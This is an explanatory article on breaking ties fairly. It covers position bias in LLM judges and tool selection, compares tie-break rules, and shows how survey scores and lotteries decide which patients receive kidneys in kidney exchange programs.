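A tester who wants to rank many options can instead estimate the effect of order along with their quality. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score s, and the log-odds that option i beats option j are sᵢ − sⱼ. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term b for each judge:

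- If i comes first, the log-odds are sᵢ − sⱼ + b.
- If i comes second, they are sᵢ − sⱼ − b.

A positive b means that the judge favours the first option. Once the tester has estimated b, the scores give a ranking without it.

This can give different results from averaging the two orders. Suppose A scores 1 more than B, B scores 1 more than C, and b is 2. Averaged over both orders, A beats B 61% of the time and B beats C 61% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two figures predicts that A will beat C 71% of the time, but A actually beats C 74% of the time when averaged over both orders.

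The method works only if the comparisons allow the effect of order to be separated from quality. Showing one pair in both orders is enough, provided that comparisons link all the options. But if a tester compares every system with one baseline and always shows the baseline first, they cannot tell whether the baseline wins because it is good or because it comes first, however much data they collect.

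Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair shown in both orders. They then kept a subset in which only 5% of pairs were swapped from a standard order. A model that ignored order predicted human preferences much less well on this subset, while their model stayed accurate. However, they assume that each judge has one fixed order effect, b. If a judge favours the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, its estimated b could be close to zero even if order decides every choice.

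These methods can make a test or ranking fairer on average, but a model can still give an arbitrary answer to someone who asks it once about two close options. Changes inside the model can make its answer independent of order, but two equally good options still need a tie-break rule.

### Four ways to break a tie

| Rule | Is it reproducible? | Is it fair? | Can people game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
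| Fixed rule, such as alphabetical order | Yes | The same option wins every time | Easily, if they choose their own names or positions |
| Lottery | Only with a recorded random seed | Each entrant has an equal chance | If they can enter twice or ask for another draw |
| Second criterion, such as price | Yes, unless that ties too | Only if the criterion is relevant | If they can fake the criterion |
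| Referral to a person | Often not | Depends on the person | If they can influence the person or the presentation |

A fixed tie-breaking rule is fine when nobody cares which option wins, as with two equally short routes. It is a poor choice when the same parties, such as suppliers, compete repeatedly, because a rule that seems neutral in one case can exclude the same one every time.

A lottery spreads wins among tied entrants, but an organiser could keep redrawing until a favourite wins. Fixing the seed before anyone knows the entrants' numbers prevents this and lets others check the result. Duplicate entries need a separate safeguard.

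A second criterion for breaking ties is best when it measures something the main score leaves out. For example, if two tools are equally suitable, choosing the cheaper one helps the user. But if ties are common, the second criterion can have a large effect even though it never overrides the main score.

A person can consider facts that the scores omit and explain the decision, but is slow and expensive, so referral makes most sense for a small number of important decisions. Order can also affect people, so the person should not always see the same supplier first.

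Any of these rules also needs a definition of a tie. Requiring exactly equal scores misses near ties, but treating scores within a margin as tied can produce inconsistent comparisons. With a margin of 0.2, a score of 5.0 ties with 5.15, and 5.15 ties with 5.3, but 5.3 beats 5.0. One solution is to apply the tie-break rule only to options within the margin of the best score, here 5.15 and 5.3.

### Filter, then draw

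Blankenstein and colleagues suggested choosing at random among the suitable tools, and tested this by having a small language model, Qwen3-14B, identify which tools were suitable. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, this cut position bias from 0.422 to 0.079 and tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108, where zero means an even split.

They tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the filter selected, 99.6% were suitable, so the draw would rarely have picked an unsuitable one. But the filter found only 88.6% of the suitable tools. When exactly two tools were suitable, the figures imply that it kept only one of them in 137 of 300 requests, so in those requests the filter determined the choice and the draw had no effect.

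Every supplier still gets a similar share over time if the filter's omissions are random, but if it keeps omitting the same tool, the bias has only moved to an earlier step, a risk Blankenstein and colleagues acknowledge. An equal draw also ignores differences between suitable tools, so a buyer who cares about price and speed should compare the tools on those before the draw.

### Who gets the kidney?

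The choice of tie-break rule can matter a lot in kidney exchanges. Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but medically incompatible. An exchange arranges swaps so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. Many exchanges use integer programming to find the largest possible set of transplants.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patient-donor pairs. The first pair can swap with either the second or the third, but not both. Either swap gives two patients kidneys, so which patient goes without depends on "details of the solver".

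They replaced this accident with a second criterion based on a survey. First, 100 people listed characteristics that they thought should or shouldn't affect priority, most often age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rare or heavy) and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Half of them saw each pair in the reverse order on the screen. Respondents chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of comparisons involving that patient, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%.

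Freedman and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these answers into a score for each type of patient. Their program works in two steps:

1. It finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney.
2. Among all solutions with that number, it chooses the one with the highest total score.

In simulations covering five years, both the original program and the new one matched about 62% of patients. The original matched all eight patient types at about the same rate, while the new one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types are hard to match. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same ranking made little difference, so the order of the types mattered far more than the gaps between their scores.

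The criterion also turns a majority view into an absolute rule. By the fitted scores, about 70% of people would choose a young patient who rarely drank and had cancer in remission over a young heavy drinker without cancer. When two solutions differ only in which of these patients they include, the program always chooses the one with the patient who rarely drank. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out this consequence of using a single score. Two patients of the same type still tie, so arbitrary details of how the solver runs still decide between them.

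Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. The respondents were online workers, and the survey used only two values for each characteristic. The researchers think patients, donors, doctors and others affected should help set the priorities.

A lottery avoids ranking patients by age or behaviour. *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) argues that every patient left out of a fixed plan will see it as unfair. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) describes similar lotteries for choosing citizens' panels. In the three-pair example, the second and third patients would each get a 50% chance.

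In larger pools, choosing among the best solutions with equal probability can still leave some patients with very little chance of being selected, because they appear in few of those solutions. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) calculate a lottery that makes the lowest chance any patient has as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. They compared it with an ordinary solver, and with the same solver after shuffling the variables and constraints, on 25 pools drawn from the records of a real exchange. Each pool had 200 patient-donor pairs and 10 donors with no patient of their own.

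The calculated lottery gave about a one-in-five chance to pairs that the ordinary solver almost always left out, without reducing the number of transplants. Shuffling did almost as well as the lottery. The table shows average results when new pairs joined every 30 days and the program could arrange swaps between two or three pairs. Waiting times include only matched patients.

| Method | Patients matched | Mean wait, in 30-day periods | Wait exceeded by the slowest 10% |
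|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary solver | 1,531.3 | 2.94 | 8.03 |
| Shuffled solver | 1,531.4 | 2.80 | 7.45 |
| Calculated lottery | 1,531.5 | 2.80 | 7.46 |

In this simulation, shuffling shortened waits as much as the calculated lottery did, probably because it gives unmatched pairs a new place in the input every month, so the same unlucky position doesn't keep excluding them. The calculated lottery still gave better odds to the patients least likely to receive a kidney in a single round.

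No tie-break rule can help a patient who isn't in any of the best solutions. Suppose patient 1 can swap only with patient 2, but patient 2 can also join a three-way swap with patients 3 and 4. The three-way swap is the largest solution, so patient 1 never gets a kidney. Choosing each swap half the time would give patient 1 a chance but lower the average number of transplants from 3 to 2.5. In about half of the pools Chang and colleagues studied, the exchange could give everyone who could take part in a two- or three-way swap some chance of a kidney by accepting solutions with at most one transplant fewer than the maximum.
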